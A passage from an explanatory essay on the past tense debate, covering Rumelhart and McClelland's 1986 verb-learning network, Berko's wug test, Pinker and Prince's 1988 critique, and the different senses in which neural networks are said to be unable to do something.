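# What the past tense debate teaches about claims that neural networks cannot do something

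## Rules, neural networks and four meanings of "cannot"

The past tense debate is a long-running dispute in cognitive science over whether people form words such as "walked" by following mental rules. It began in 1986, when the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a neural network (a system of simple connected units that learns from examples) that formed English past tenses without being given a rule. In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued in a detailed critique, *On Language and Connectionism*, that the network did the job badly and that much of the trouble came from the kind of network it was.

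The past tense debate was part of a bigger question about what neural networks can and cannot do. People still argue about that question, though the networks are now mostly large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some people say that networks cannot reason or cannot learn grammar, and others say that networks will soon do everything. Judging such claims takes some linguistics, a little arithmetic and close attention to what "cannot" means.

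### Regular verbs, irregular verbs and the wug test

A regular English verb forms its past tense by adding -ed, which is pronounced in three ways. "Walked" ends in a t sound because the k before it is voiceless, meaning that the vocal cords do not vibrate. "Jogged" ends in a d sound because g is voiced. A stem that already ends in t or d takes an extra syllable, as in "patted". Speakers apply the pattern even to sounds that English lacks, such as the ch in the German pronunciation of Bach. In an example that Pinker and Prince adapt from the linguist Morris Halle, anyone who pronounces the name that way and turns it into a verb will form the past tense with a t sound.

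Pinker and Prince count about 180 irregular verbs. A few are one-offs, like go/went. Many more fall into loose families of verbs that sound alike, such as sing/sang and ring/rang, or hit and cut, which do not change. McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002) cites Pinker's figure that 86% of the thousand most common verbs still take the regular ending.

A child who says "walked" may simply have heard the word, so the psycholinguist Jean Berko tested children on made-up words in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). One card showed a birdlike creature called a wug and then two of them, and the child had to say what the two were. Researchers now call any such test a wug test. In one past tense item, Berko showed a man swinging an object. She told the child that the man knew how to rick and had done the same thing yesterday, then had the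 child finish the sentence "Yesterday he ...".

The children were between four and seven. Of those who answered, 91% said "wugs" and 73% said "ricked", forms they could not have memorised. Berko concluded that they had "rules of extension" for dealing with new words.

Her other results are messier. Only 33% of the children gave "motted" for "mot", and 31% gave "bodded" for "bod", although 73% could produce the real word "melted". Most of the others repeated the bare stem, as if it were already a past tense. So the children's rule, if they had one, did not yet cover the third ending. Of the twelve adults in the study, three quarters turned "gling" into "glang" or "glung", and half turned "bing" into "bang" or "bung"; only one of 86 children said "bang". The adults obviously knew the regular ending, but they often followed the pattern of "sing" and "cling" instead. Any theory of the past tense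 has to explain both why the regular ending can go on almost any verb and why similar words influence the form people choose.

Children also produce evidence outside the laboratory. After using "came" correctly, they start to say "comed". Linguists call this overregularisation, and it impressed them because children do not hear "comed" from adults. The error can persist even when a child has just heard the correct form. Berko once misread a card and told a child that the bell rang. When asked what the bell did, the child said "ringed", and said it again after a correction.

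### Rules with variables

"Rule" here means a symbolic rule, which is an operation stated over a variable. Pinker and Prince write the past tense rule as Past(x) = x + "ed", where x stands for any verb stem. A more specific entry, Past(go) = went, blocks the general rule wherever both would apply, which is why adults do not say "goed".

McClelland and Patterson doubt that the mind contains such a rule. They argue that because the rule requires only that x be a verb stem, the verb's meaning, sound and frequency should make no difference. A stem that resembles nothing in English should get its ending as readily as one that rhymes with "walk". The rule cannot produce "glang", so its defenders need another source for it.

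### Units, weights and training

A neural network has no obvious place for an x. It has units, each with a level of activity, and connections between them, each with a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds the results. In symbols, the input to unit $i$ is $\sum_j w_{ij}a_j$, where $a_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from $j$ to $i$. In the simplest networks, a unit switches on if this total passes a threshold.

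The linguist Joe Pater (2018) gives a very small example in *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60*. Two input units, for "black" and "star", connect to one output unit with weights of 0.75 and 0.34. The output unit comes on when its total input exceeds a threshold of 0.5. A black star switches on both inputs, for a total of 1.09, so the output comes on. A black diamond gives 0.75, which is also enough, but a white star gives only 0.34, so the output stays off. The network separates black things from the rest using only two weights and a threshold.

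Training changes those numbers. Suppose that the white star should have switched the output on. Rumelhart and McClelland used a procedure that Frank Rosenblatt had developed for such networks around 1960. When the output wrongly stays off, the procedure raises the weights from the active inputs by a small amount and lowers the threshold by the same amount. With a step of 0.1, the "star" weight becomes 0.44 and the threshold 0.4, so the white star now switches the output on. When the output wrongly comes on, the procedure lowers those weights and raises the threshold instead. Over many repetitions, the network arrives at weights that give the right answers, if such weights exist.

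For the past tense, the input units stand for features of the stem's sound and the output units for features of the past form. A network that maps input features directly to output features is called a pattern associator. It generalises by similarity. A new stem switches on many of the same input units as similar-sounding stems in the training set, so it gets a similar ending.

Adding layers of units between input and output lets a network compute things that a pattern associator cannot. These layers need a different training method, because nobody can say directly what a unit in the middle should have done. The usual method is backpropagation. Thomas and McClelland explain in *Connectionist models of cognition* that it works out how a change in each weight would affect the network's overall error, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Large language models are layered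 networks of this kind. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the basic idea has not changed since the early networks, but the weights can now number in the trillions, and so can the words and pieces of words in the training text.

### Why verbs became the test case

In the 1980s most cognitive scientists took intelligence to be the processing of symbols according to rules. Pinker and Prince call this the field's "central dogma", and language was its best example. Children's use of forms like "ricked" and "comed" was standard evidence that they learn rules and don't only imitate.

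Rumelhart and McClelland chose the past tense for that reason. If a network without rules could reproduce the behaviour that everyone took as the sign of a rule, inferring rules in the head from rule-like behaviour would look much less safe. They borrowed an illustration from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A rule can describe a honeycomb's regular structure, but the structure comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, and no part of the mechanism contains the rule.

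Pinker and Prince wrote that many observers felt connectionism (the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks) would "stand or fall" on language. The past tense was also a convenient test case, because it is a small system with both a general pattern and exceptions, and psychologists had already collected years of children's mistakes to compare with a model's.

### Three relations between networks and rules

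Even if a network passes a wug test, that alone does not show that the mind has no rules, because a network and a rule can be related in several ways. Pinker and Prince distinguished three of them.

The network may implement the rule. The circuit diagram of a computer running a theorem-proving program shows no theorems and no program, yet the program describes exactly what the computer does. Pinker and Prince give a simple example, a pattern associator in which the weight from each input feature to the same output feature is 1 and every other weight is 0. Its output is always the same as its input. The network carries out the rule "copy x" exactly, although no part of it stores or reads an instruction.

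The network may instead replace the rule. Pinker and Prince call this eliminative connectionism, and they read Rumelhart and McClelland this way. On this view, the rule is a useful but approximate summary of the behaviour, and the units and weights give the exact account. Thomas and McClelland report that some connectionists also argue that human behaviour only approximates symbolic rules. The adults who said "glang" would fit that view.

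The third possibility is that theories of language still use symbols, but networks force linguists to revise which ones. Pinker and Prince placed the 1986 network mainly in this category, although its makers described it differently. Its units stood for odd three-part slices of sound, and one could extract an unorthodox theory of English from them and test it like any other.

Pinker and Prince proposed a test for whether a network implements a rule or replaces it, which is to ask why the network has its structure. If the structure makes sense only to someone who has the rule in mind, the network implements the rule. If there are independent reasons for the structure and the regularity results from it, the rule is a by-product. The test is awkward to apply to a large language model because its designers put no grammar into it and training produces most of its internal organisation.

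Researchers can now examine a network's internal states directly. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the internal states of several language models from a formula that pairs each word with a role, for example "clever" with "adjective of the subject". By editing the pairs, they could make a model that had received "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behave as if the lawyer were the clever one. Such edits worked about 90% of the time in GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks realise symbolic structure approximately, a position between implementation and replacement that they call limitivism.

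The missing 10% is weaker support for "approximately" than it may seem, since an edit can also fail because the researchers' formula is slightly wrong. Another of their results is stronger support. They trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from the internal states of GPT-OSS, and it reached 71% accuracy in the model's middle layer. When they gave the same decoder the tidied-up states from their formula, accuracy rose to 96%. That makes sense if the model contains the symbolic structure in a blurred form.

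### Four claims in one word

"Neural networks cannot do X" can express any of four claims, and evidence can refute one without refuting the other three. Some invented sentences about the wug test show how the claims differ.

The first kind of claim is an in-principle one, such as "No neural network of any kind could form the past tense of a verb it has never encountered." A single network that does so refutes this, however large it is and however unlike a child. Establishing the claim would take a proof, because no number of failures is enough. In-principle claims about what networks can compute were already doubtful long before 1986. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that neuron-like units can act as logic gates, and Pinker and Prince say they do not doubt that a multilayer network could implement a system of rules. Rumelhart and McClelland had expected the objection that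 networks lack computational power, and thought it mistaken. What a network can learn from examples is a separate and harder question.

A class-bound claim is more modest, such as "A pattern associator trained on a few hundred verbs cannot form the past tense of a verb that resembles none of them." Only a pattern associator with that sort of training can refute it, so a large language model that passes the test does not count against it. This restriction is easy to overlook, and both camps can benefit from overlooking it. A critic may show that one network fails and announce a limit on networks in general, or an enthusiast may answer a fair complaint about an old network by pointing to a new one. The critic should also fix the class beforehand, because if every network that succeeds is afterwards ruled outside the class, no network can refute the claim.

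Even perfect performance would not refute an explanatory claim such as "A network that gets every past tense right still does not form them as people do." Berko's figures show why. A network that learned "motted" as early and as easily as "ricked" would do better than the children she tested but would be a worse model of them. A network would be evidence against the claim if it made children's mistakes, in the same order, after a comparable amount of language. Griffiths and colleagues put that amount at roughly 10 million to 100 million words, and they would compare reaction times and patterns of error as well as accuracy.

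Still, a network's success bears indirectly on explanatory claims. Much of the case for rules in the mind was the argument that people do something, only rules could do it, and so people use rules. A network that does the same thing with no rules built in removes the second premise, and Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks have done this to several of the classic arguments. The mind may still use rules, but that claim needs other support. However, the networks may have succeeded by developing something like symbols of their own, as McCoy and colleagues think, and in that case part of the second premise is restored.

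The last kind is the forecast. Somebody in 1988 might have written, "No neural network will pass a wug test before 2000 unless its designers build in the rules." A network that passed without built-in rules would refute this only if it did so before 2000. A forecast can fail even if its author understood the existing networks well, because somebody may invent a better one. It can also come true simply because nobody tried to build a network that would pass.

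A forecast that networks will do something "soon" can't be proved wrong unless it gives a date, but a forecast that they will never do it needs no date because the first success would refute it.

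## The 1986 network that formed past tenses without rules

Rumelhart and McClelland trained their network to take the sounds of a verb stem, such as "walk", and produce the sounds of its past tense. The network had no information about meaning or spelling, and no list of irregular verbs. A fixed encoder turned the stem into a pattern of active units. A layer of weights, the only part that changed during training, turned that pattern into a second one, which a fixed decoder turned back into a word.

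### Turning "cat" into three-sound pieces

Words vary in length and the order of their sounds matters, but the network had a fixed set of input units, each either on or off. If each unit stood for a single sound, "cat" and "tack" would turn on the same units, because both contain a k, a t and the same vowel.

Rumelhart and McClelland adapted the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren's 1969 solution of describing each sound together with its two neighbours, and called the three-sound pieces Wickelphones. If # marks the edge of a word, "cat" becomes the set #ka, kat, at#, while "tack" becomes #ta, tak, ak#. The network does not need to store the order of the pieces, because these three fit together in only one way, although Pinker and Prince later found words in other languages for which this fails. The pieces also contain the sounds that the past tense depends on. The last piece shows whether a regular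 verb needs a t, a d or an extra syllable, and in "sing" it also contains the vowel that changes to make "sang".

There are too many Wickelphones. With 35 distinct sounds, Pinker and Prince count 45,325 of them, and connecting every input Wickelphone to every output Wickelphone would take over two billion weights. Wickelphones are also too specific. What the network learned about words ending in "ack" would not help it with words ending in "ap", although k and p are both voiceless and regular verbs ending in either form the past tense with the same t sound.

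### Turning sounds into features

The encoder therefore broke each Wickelphone into smaller pieces called Wickelfeatures. Rumelhart and McClelland first described every sound by four properties:

- whether it is a vowel, an interrupted consonant such as k or m, or a continuous consonant such as s or l
- which subtype it belongs to, for example stop or nasal, or high or low vowel
- whether the speaker makes it at the front, middle or back of the mouth
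- whether it is voiced or voiceless, or, for a vowel, long or short

A Wickelfeature combines one property from each of three neighbouring sounds. In the Wickelphone kat, the k and the t are both voiceless stops, so its Wickelfeatures include "interrupted, vowel, interrupted", "stop, vowel, stop" and "voiceless, vowel, voiceless". Each Wickelphone switches on 16 Wickelfeatures, so the three in "cat" switch on at most 48, or fewer if they share any. The middle Wickelphone of "came" also has the feature "interrupted, vowel, interrupted", and because words share features in this way, what the network learns about one word affects others.

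Rumelhart and McClelland kept 460 of the 1,210 possible combinations, mainly by dropping those that paired different kinds of property on the two outer sounds. So the network had 460 input units, 460 output units and 211,600 connections.

They also deliberately blurred the input to make similar words overlap more, which encouraged the network to generalise. For every Wickelfeature that belonged to a word, the encoder switched on about 90% of the others that matched it in the middle and on one side. A given word always got the same extra units.

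This encoding contains linguistic knowledge, though no past tense rule. The designers chose to represent voicing and to give the ends of words their own features, and the regular ending depends on both.

### One layer of weights

Each output unit adds up the weights from the active input units, as described earlier, and compares the total with its threshold. In this network the comparison only set the odds. If $\text{net}_i$ is the total for output unit $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its threshold, the unit comes on with probability

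$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{net}_i-\theta_i)/T}}$$

$T$ controls how random the unit is, and Rumelhart and McClelland set it to 200. The unit has a 50% chance of turning on when its total equals the threshold. The chance rises to 73% when the total is 200 above the threshold, and to 95% when it is 600 above.

During training, the program compared each output unit with the correct past tense form. Let $t_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ should be on and 0 if it should be off, let $o_i$ be what the unit actually did, and let $a_j$ be 1 if input unit $j$ is active. In symbols, Rosenblatt's procedure, known as the perceptron procedure, is:

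$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i-o_i)\,a_j \qquad\qquad \Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,(t_i-o_i)$$

When an output unit is right, $t_i - o_i$ is zero and its weights and threshold stay the same. The step size $\eta$ was 1. Suppose a verb switches on 100 input units and one output unit wrongly stays off. The correction adds 100 to that unit's total and takes 1 off its threshold, so if its chance of coming on was 50%, it rises to about 62%.

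The randomness slowed learning, as Rumelhart and McClelland intended. They note that it makes the influence of regular verbs on irregular ones last much longer. How long the network regularises irregular verbs is therefore partly a design choice.

All the weights started at zero, and each of the 460 output units learned its own yes-or-no answer independently of the others. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) describes the network in modern terms as a linear classifier with many labels. A single-layer network like this can't learn some mappings, however long it trains.

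### How the same weights hold a rule and an exception

Rumelhart and McClelland also built a miniature network, with eight input and eight output units, because it is hard to see what 211,600 weights are doing. Each input pattern switched on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8, which makes 18 possible patterns. The regular output kept the first two units and swapped 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 became 2-4-8. The only exception was 1-4-7, which had to stay the same.

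They trained the miniature first on the exception and one regular pattern, then on all 18 patterns together. It gets the exception right only if output unit 7 comes on. That unit's total is the sum of the weights from inputs 1, 4 and 7. In the miniature, $T$ was 15 and the thresholds were zero, so the printed weights give the following chances that unit 7 comes on.

| Training so far | Weights from inputs 1, 4 and 7 | Total | Chance that unit 7 comes on |
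|---|---|---|---|
| Exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each | 12, 12, 12 | 36 | 92% |
| Then all 18 patterns, 10 times | 11, 11, −35 | −13 | 30% |
| All 18 patterns, 40 times | 20, 22, −50 | −8 | 37% |
| All 18 patterns, 500 times | 71, 70, −92 | 49 | 96% |

At first the network learns two unrelated patterns well. Training then adds the regular patterns, in all of which a 7 should become an 8. This pushes the weight from input 7 to output 7 far down, and the exception comes out regularised. Once the network makes few mistakes on the regular patterns, they cause few corrections, and the exception's corrections can accumulate. Inputs 1 and 4 end up with large positive weights to output 7, which outweigh the −92 from input 7 only when both are active. For the regular pattern 2-4-7, the total is −28 + 70 − 92 = −50, so output 7 correctly stays off.

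The network stores each exception across many weights, and no part of it marks the verb as irregular. The dip and recovery in its accuracy on irregular verbs require only a change in the training data, while the learning procedure stays the same.

### Choosing an output word

Each output unit turns on or off independently, so the active units almost never correspond to exactly one word. The decoder therefore searches for the word that fits them best.

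For verbs in the training set, Rumelhart and McClelland gave the decoder a short list of candidates. For "give" these were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". The decoder credits each candidate with the active Wickelfeatures it accounts for. If two candidates account for the same feature, the decoder divides the credit in proportion to the number of features each accounts for alone. For example, if "gave" alone accounts for 30 active features and "gived" alone accounts for 10, "gave" gets three quarters of the credit for each feature they share. A candidate's response strength is its final share of all the features.

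For new verbs, the decoder chose among strings of fewer than 20 sounds, built from Wickelphones that occur somewhere in the verb collection. A short list of candidates would have missed any bizarre answer that nobody had thought to include. Candidates were hand-picked only in the short-list method, although Kirov and Cotterell write that they were hand-picked for each test verb. Choosing freely among strings took 28 hours of computer time for 86 verbs, and Rumelhart and McClelland estimated that doing so throughout training would have taken more than three years.

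The decoder learned nothing, but when it also required neighbouring pieces to fit together, it usually recovered the right word from a pattern with only a little over 60% of its features correct.

### The training schedule

The 506 verbs came from a standard count of word frequencies in written English. Rumelhart and McClelland divided them into three groups by frequency. The ten most frequent were "come", "get", "give", "look", "take", "go", "have", "live", "feel" and "make", of which only "look" and "live" are regular. The middle group had 410 verbs, 334 of them regular. The least frequent group had 86 verbs, 72 of them regular.

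The network first went through the ten frequent verbs ten times. The other 410 were then added all at once, and the network went through the full list of 420 another 190 times. Regular verbs made up 20% of the list on the tenth pass and 80% on the eleventh. In total, the network was shown a stem with its past tense 79,900 times.

Rumelhart and McClelland based their training schedule on the idea that a child first masters a few very common verbs, mostly irregular, and then learns many more in a burst. They admitted that the schedule made this change more abrupt than it is for a child, and Pinker and Prince later denied that children go through such a change at all.

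The 86 rarest verbs took no part in training. Kirov and Cotterell say that the 1986 study trained and tested its network on the same 506 verbs and held no data out, but the original chapter contradicts them. It reports that the network never received those 86 verbs during training and that the weights stayed fixed while it was tested on them. (The chapter has a slip of its own, giving the number of trained verbs as 460 in one place, where its other counts make it 420.)

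The held-back verbs matter because a network of this size might memorise its training set. Rumelhart and McClelland explain that a network can store as many unrelated pairs as it has input units, if the input patterns are mathematically independent. Theirs had 460 input units and 420 verbs to learn, so good performance on those 420 verbs is weak evidence that it had found a pattern.

### First right, then wrong, then right again

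By the end of training, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. The route it took there interested psychologists more.

During the first ten passes, the network did as well on the frequent irregular verbs as on the regular ones, and the response strength of forms like "came" rose above 0.5. When training expanded to the other verbs, the strength of these correct forms fell sharply and that of forms like "comed" and "camed" jumped. From about pass 11 to pass 30, the regularised forms together were stronger than the correct one. After that the correct form was stronger again, and by pass 200 the strength of every alternative was below 0.1. This is the U-shaped learning curve that psychologists had described in children.

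The curve is an average over eight irregular verbs in one long run of the program. It also measures how well each form on a short list fits the output, which is not quite the same as measuring what the network would have produced without the list. Still, the network produced the dip with one learning procedure and no separate stage for discovering a rule. The usual explanation for the dip had been that children memorise "came", then discover the rule and apply it too widely, and then learn the exceptions.

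### Families of irregular verbs

The network also learned patterns among the exceptions. Verbs whose past tense is the same as the present, such as "hit" and "cut", all end in t or d. The linguist Joan Bybee and the psychologist Dan Slobin had found in 1982 that preschoolers extend this pattern. When asked for the past tense of verbs ending in t or d, the children left them unchanged 157 times and added a regular ending 42 times. They left other verbs unchanged 34 times and added a regular ending 203 times. Between passes 21 and 30, the network favoured the same forms as the children. For verbs ending in t or d, the unchanged form had a strength of 0.41 and the regularised form 0.32. For other verbs, the figures were 0.11 and 0.52.

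The results for verbs that change their vowel were more mixed. Bybee and Slobin had recorded how often preschoolers regularised each type in ordinary speech. For the network, Rumelhart and McClelland divided the strength of the regularised forms by the combined strength of the regularised and correct forms.

| Verbs like | Preschoolers | Network, passes 11–15 | Network, passes 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
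| blow/blew | 80% | 86% | 61% |
| sing/sang | 55% | 76% | 40% |
| bite/bit | 34% | 72% | 46% |
| break/broke | 32% | 80% | 61% |
| feel/felt | 13% | 67% | 44% |
| catch/caught | 10% | 69% | 48% |

Rumelhart and McClelland call the similarity in rank order remarkable, and the match is fairly close in the earliest period. But the children hardly ever regularised verbs like "catch", while the network strongly favoured doing so. By passes 21 to 30, verbs like "sing" had dropped from third place to last. Nobody knew which passes corresponded to the children's ages, so we cannot tell from the data which column is the fair comparison.

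The network also matched children more subtly, in how the mix of errors changed over time. Younger children tend to say "goed", and forms like "wented" become more common later. In the network, the "goed" type was much stronger at first, and the two types were about equal by pass 100. Pinker and Prince disputed the explanation but gave the model credit for addressing several such findings that its designers had not had in mind.

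### The 86 new verbs

The network got 91% of the Wickelfeatures right on verbs it had not been trained on. That figure overstates its success, since a word can have most of its features right and still be the wrong word. The decoder's free choices are more informative. Rumelhart and McClelland counted any word with a strength of at least 0.2 as a response.

For 48 of the 72 new regular verbs, the network produced only the correct past tense. For another 12 it produced the correct form and at least one other form, for six it produced only wrong forms, and for six, including "jump" and "soak", it produced no response. Rumelhart and McClelland describe this as 60 correct out of the 66 verbs that got a response. If only the strongest response to each verb counts and the six verbs with no response are included, the network got 55 out of 72 right, or 76%.

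The successes are real generalisation. The network never gave a new verb the wrong version of the regular ending, such as a d sound where English requires a t. Some of the failures also make sense. It turned "slip" into "slept", following the pattern of "sleep", and "catch" into "catched", as someone who had never heard "caught" might. It also produced "wept" and "clung", though it had not been trained on "weep" or "cling", but its responses for "weeped" and "clinged" were slightly stronger.

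Other answers were very strange. The network gave seven verbs a double ending, as in "typted" for "typed" and "stepted" for "stepped". Its responses for "mail" included "membled", and its strongest response for "tour" was "toureder". Rumelhart and McClelland thought people were unlikely to make these last two mistakes. They suggested that extra connections among the output units might remove them, but had not had time to try this. They expected people to produce double endings occasionally, but knew of no report that anyone had.

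### What Rumelhart and McClelland concluded about rules

Some of Rumelhart and McClelland's conclusions are modest. At the start of the chapter, they say that networks may provide a mechanism sufficient for lawful behaviour without storing any rules. They add that rules still describe people's behaviour fairly closely, and they claim only that their encoding is good enough for the past tenses of about 500 common verbs. The results support these conclusions. Without a stored rule, the network added the correct regular ending to dozens of new verbs and regularised irregular verbs that it had previously got right. Those two behaviours had been the standard evidence that children have a rule in their heads, but they could no longer establish this alone.

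By the end of the chapter, Rumelhart and McClelland make much bigger claims. They write that their model accounts for "all of the major features" of how children acquire the past tense. The table of vowel-changing verbs alone makes that doubtful. They also say that there is "no induction problem", meaning that the learner does not have to infer a general pattern from examples. "The child need not figure out what the rules are", they write, or even that there are any. But the network did have to learn from examples which sounds go with which ending. It did so through thousands of small corrections instead of by testing hypotheses, and its task was easier because someone had already matched every stem with its past tense. Pinker and Prince replied that the induction problem belongs to the task, so no choice of mechanism can remove it.

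The larger mistake was to conclude that children form past tenses without rules because a network without rules can produce "comed". The detailed comparisons with children were supposed to justify that conclusion, but they provided only part of the evidence needed.

At the end of the chapter, Rumelhart and McClelland suspected that similar ideas would prove useful for other aspects of language learning, and they called their work a step toward a revised understanding of language in general. They gave no date for this forecast and no way to test it. By 1988, according to Pinker and Prince, many researchers already believed that rule-based theories might be obsolete. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the debate, but they thought the model's core ideas had spread through many areas of language research and had turned attention to the statistical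 patterns in what people hear and read. If they are right, the forecast has held up better than the chapter's more confident claim about children.

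## Pinker and Prince's critique of 1988

Pinker and Prince called the 1986 network a tour de force but argued, over about 120 journal pages, that it was wrong. They admired its predictions for being precise enough to check against English grammar and records of children's speech. They admitted that few models of any kind could survive such scrutiny.

Pinker and Prince make eight charges in their abstract. They did not sort them by scope, but some apply only to the 1986 network, and others apply to any network that turns the sounds of a stem directly into the sounds of its past tense. The last two charges are about children.

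| Charge | Example | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The network cannot represent certain words | Two words of an Australian language get the same code | This network |
| 2. It cannot learn many rules | Forming a new word by saying a word twice | Its class |
| 3. It can learn rules that no human language has | Saying every word backwards | Its class |
| 4. It cannot explain regularities in how words are built and pronounced | "Kicked" and "hooked" end in the same sound for the same reason | Its class |
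| 5. It cannot explain why regular and irregular verbs differ | A baseball player "flied out" | Its class |
| 6. It fails to master the English past tense | No answer for "jump" | This network, and possibly its class |
| 7. It explains two facts about children wrongly | "Comed" after "came"; "ated" | Children |
| 8. It explains two other facts about children no better than rules would | Children often leave verbs like "hit" unchanged | Children |

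### What the encoding lost and what it added

The first charge, that the network cannot tell some words apart, can be proved with one example. The encoder described each word by the set of three-sound pieces in it. In the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means ramrod straight. Both words contain the pieces #al, alg, lga, gal and al#, and no others. The longer word contains three of those pieces twice, but a unit that is either on or off cannot record the repetition. The network would therefore receive the same input for both words, and no amount of training could make it treat them differently.

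None of the English verbs in the 1986 study clashed in this way, so the flaw did not affect the network there. A second flaw mattered more for English. "Slit" and "silt" contain the same four sounds but have no three-sound pieces in common. Speakers evidently find such words similar, because they sometimes swap neighbouring sounds, as when "brid" became "bird" and "hross" became "horse". Breaking the pieces into features helped only a little. Measured by features, "brid" is as far from "bird" as it is from "bald".

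Pinker and Prince traced both flaws to one cause. The pieces had to be three sounds long so that the decoder could work out their order, but many sound patterns involve only two neighbouring sounds, and the third interferes. They said that refining the pieces could not fix this. However, a designer can drop the pieces and give each position in the word its own units, so the first criticism does not extend to other networks.

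Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever argued in a companion critique that the same encoding had helped the network too much. *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (Seidenberg and Plaut, 2014) summarises their argument as a claim that theoretically uninteresting details of the program produced its apparent successes. One example is the deliberate blurring of the input, which neural networks in general do not require. The blurring added extra features that always matched the word's own in the middle and differed only on one side. Pinker and Prince agreed that this partly restored the single sound as a unit, and that it favoured patterns between adjacent sounds, which is where languages usually have them.

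Lachter and Bever also noticed that the network had far more features for the edges of words, including the end, where English puts its past tense ending, than for the same sounds in the middle. Rumelhart and McClelland had dropped features with mismatched outer sounds, but the edge of a word has no properties that could mismatch, so all the edge features survived.

This is a fair objection to the idea that the network learned everything from examples, but a weaker one to the idea that it had no past tense rule, since features for voicing and word edges do not contain a rule for adding -ed. The two critiques also weaken each other a little. If the encoding caused many of the network's failures and many of its successes, then neither the failures nor the successes are much evidence about networks with a different encoding.

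### What a network that hears only sounds cannot know

Pinker and Prince estimated that hundreds of languages, and probably thousands, form words by repeating all or part of a word, roughly as in "boom-boom". A pattern associator can memorise how particular sounds double. But it has no way to represent "the stem" independently of its sounds, so it has no general way to repeat a stem unlike those in its training data. Pinker and Prince wrote that the concept "Copy the stem" is "unlearnable" for the network.

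English provides a simpler case. "Ring" and "wring" sound identical, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". A network that receives only sounds must give both verbs the same past tense. As in the Oykangand example, no amount of training can change this, and here no other encoding of sound can either.

Verbs that come from nouns cause similar trouble. A batter who hits a catchable fly ball "flied out", not "flew out". A hockey player "high-sticked" an opponent, and an army "ringed" a city. Pinker and Prince explain that only verb roots can be irregular. "To fly out" comes from the noun "fly", short for "fly ball", so speakers use the regular ending even though the verb sounds like the irregular "fly". They must therefore know something about the word besides how it sounds.

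An obvious repair is to add input units for meaning. Pinker and Prince replied that meaning is a poor guide to the past tense. "Hit", "strike" and "slap" are close in meaning, but their past tenses are "hit", "struck" and "slapped". "Stand" and "understand" are far apart in meaning, but they change in the same way. This shows that a network should mostly ignore meaning, but not that it couldn't learn to. Pinker and Prince also considered adding a few units just to tell words apart. They thought this might help with pairs like "ring" and "wring", though nobody would know until somebody tried it, and they called it "a hack" at best.

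The fourth charge is that the model does not explain why the past tense shares its sound pattern with other English endings. The same choice between a t sound, a d sound and an extra syllable appears in passives, such as "was kicked", "was slugged" and "was patted", and in adjectives made from nouns, such as "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed". The plural works in nearly the same way, as in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses", and so does the possessive, as in "Pat's", "Fred's" and "George's". Pinker and Prince counted about eleven places where English uses the pattern. In their account, English has one basic past tense ending, d, and general rules of pronunciation adjust it. If each ending had its own network, every network would have to learn the pattern separately, and the match among them would be a coincidence.

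That is a good argument against a separate network for every ending. It is much weaker against a single network that learns all the endings together, because such a network could use what it learned from plurals to form past tenses.

### Where the 67 per cent comes from

The critique's 67% accuracy figure covers only the 72 regular verbs that the network was not trained on. It excludes the 420 training verbs, on which the network made almost no errors, and the 14 new irregular verbs. People often repeat the figure as if it covered all the verbs. Kirov and Cotterell, for instance, describe it as Pinker and Prince's estimate for "English verb stems".

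Pinker and Prince counted 24 of the 72 new regular verbs (33%) as failures, leaving 48 successes (67%). But for 12 of the 24 failures, the network had produced the correct form along with a wrong one. The 67% therefore includes only verbs for which the correct form was the network's only answer. Counting only the strongest answer to each verb gives 76%, as explained earlier.

The kinds of failure are more informative than the total. Pinker and Prince judged that the model got 20 of the 72 verbs (28%) wrong in ways that people would not. These included "squakt" for "squatted", "maded" for "mated", "hug" left unchanged, and six verbs for which the model gave no answer strong enough to count ("jump", "pump", "soak", "warm", "trail" and "glare").

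Rumelhart and McClelland had defended such lapses by pointing out that children do not apply rules perfectly either. Pinker and Prince replied that children outgrow their errors, and that no adult speaking under no pressure fails to find a past tense for "soak". They compared the network to a model of a car engine that could imitate an engine failing to start on a cold morning but not an engine running.

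People hesitate over verbs that resemble families of irregular verbs, but the six verbs that drew no response from the network do not. They resemble each other or other verbs that the network got wrong, as "jump" resembles "pump" and "trail" resembles "mail". Pinker and Prince inferred that the network had learned responses to particular sounds and had no general rule to apply when those sounds were unfamiliar. Somebody who knows the rule "add -ed to any stem" needs no practice with verbs in "-ump".

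Their explanation is plausible, though they admitted that the causes were hard to reconstruct. The network had also trained on only 336 regular verbs. With several thousand, few stems would have had unfamiliar sounds, and the same design might have scored far better. The 67% score is therefore evidence that this network failed, but not of how much of the failure was due to limits shared by all networks of its class.

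### Where "comed" and "ated" come from

Rumelhart and McClelland had considered the U-shaped curve (first "came", then "comed", then "came" again) their best evidence. Pinker and Prince pointed out that the curve turned down exactly when the share of regular verbs in the training list jumped from 20% to 80%. Nothing inside the network caused it to move from one stage to the next. A different change in the training list could have produced almost any other curve.

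So they checked whether children go through such a change. The psychologist Roger Brown had recorded three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development. Pinker and Prince counted the different verbs each child used in samples of 713 utterances. Regular verbs always made up between 37% and 61% of these, and averaged close to half across the children at every stage. Adam and Eve began to overregularise at the third stage and Sarah at the fifth, with no surge of regular verbs beforehand.

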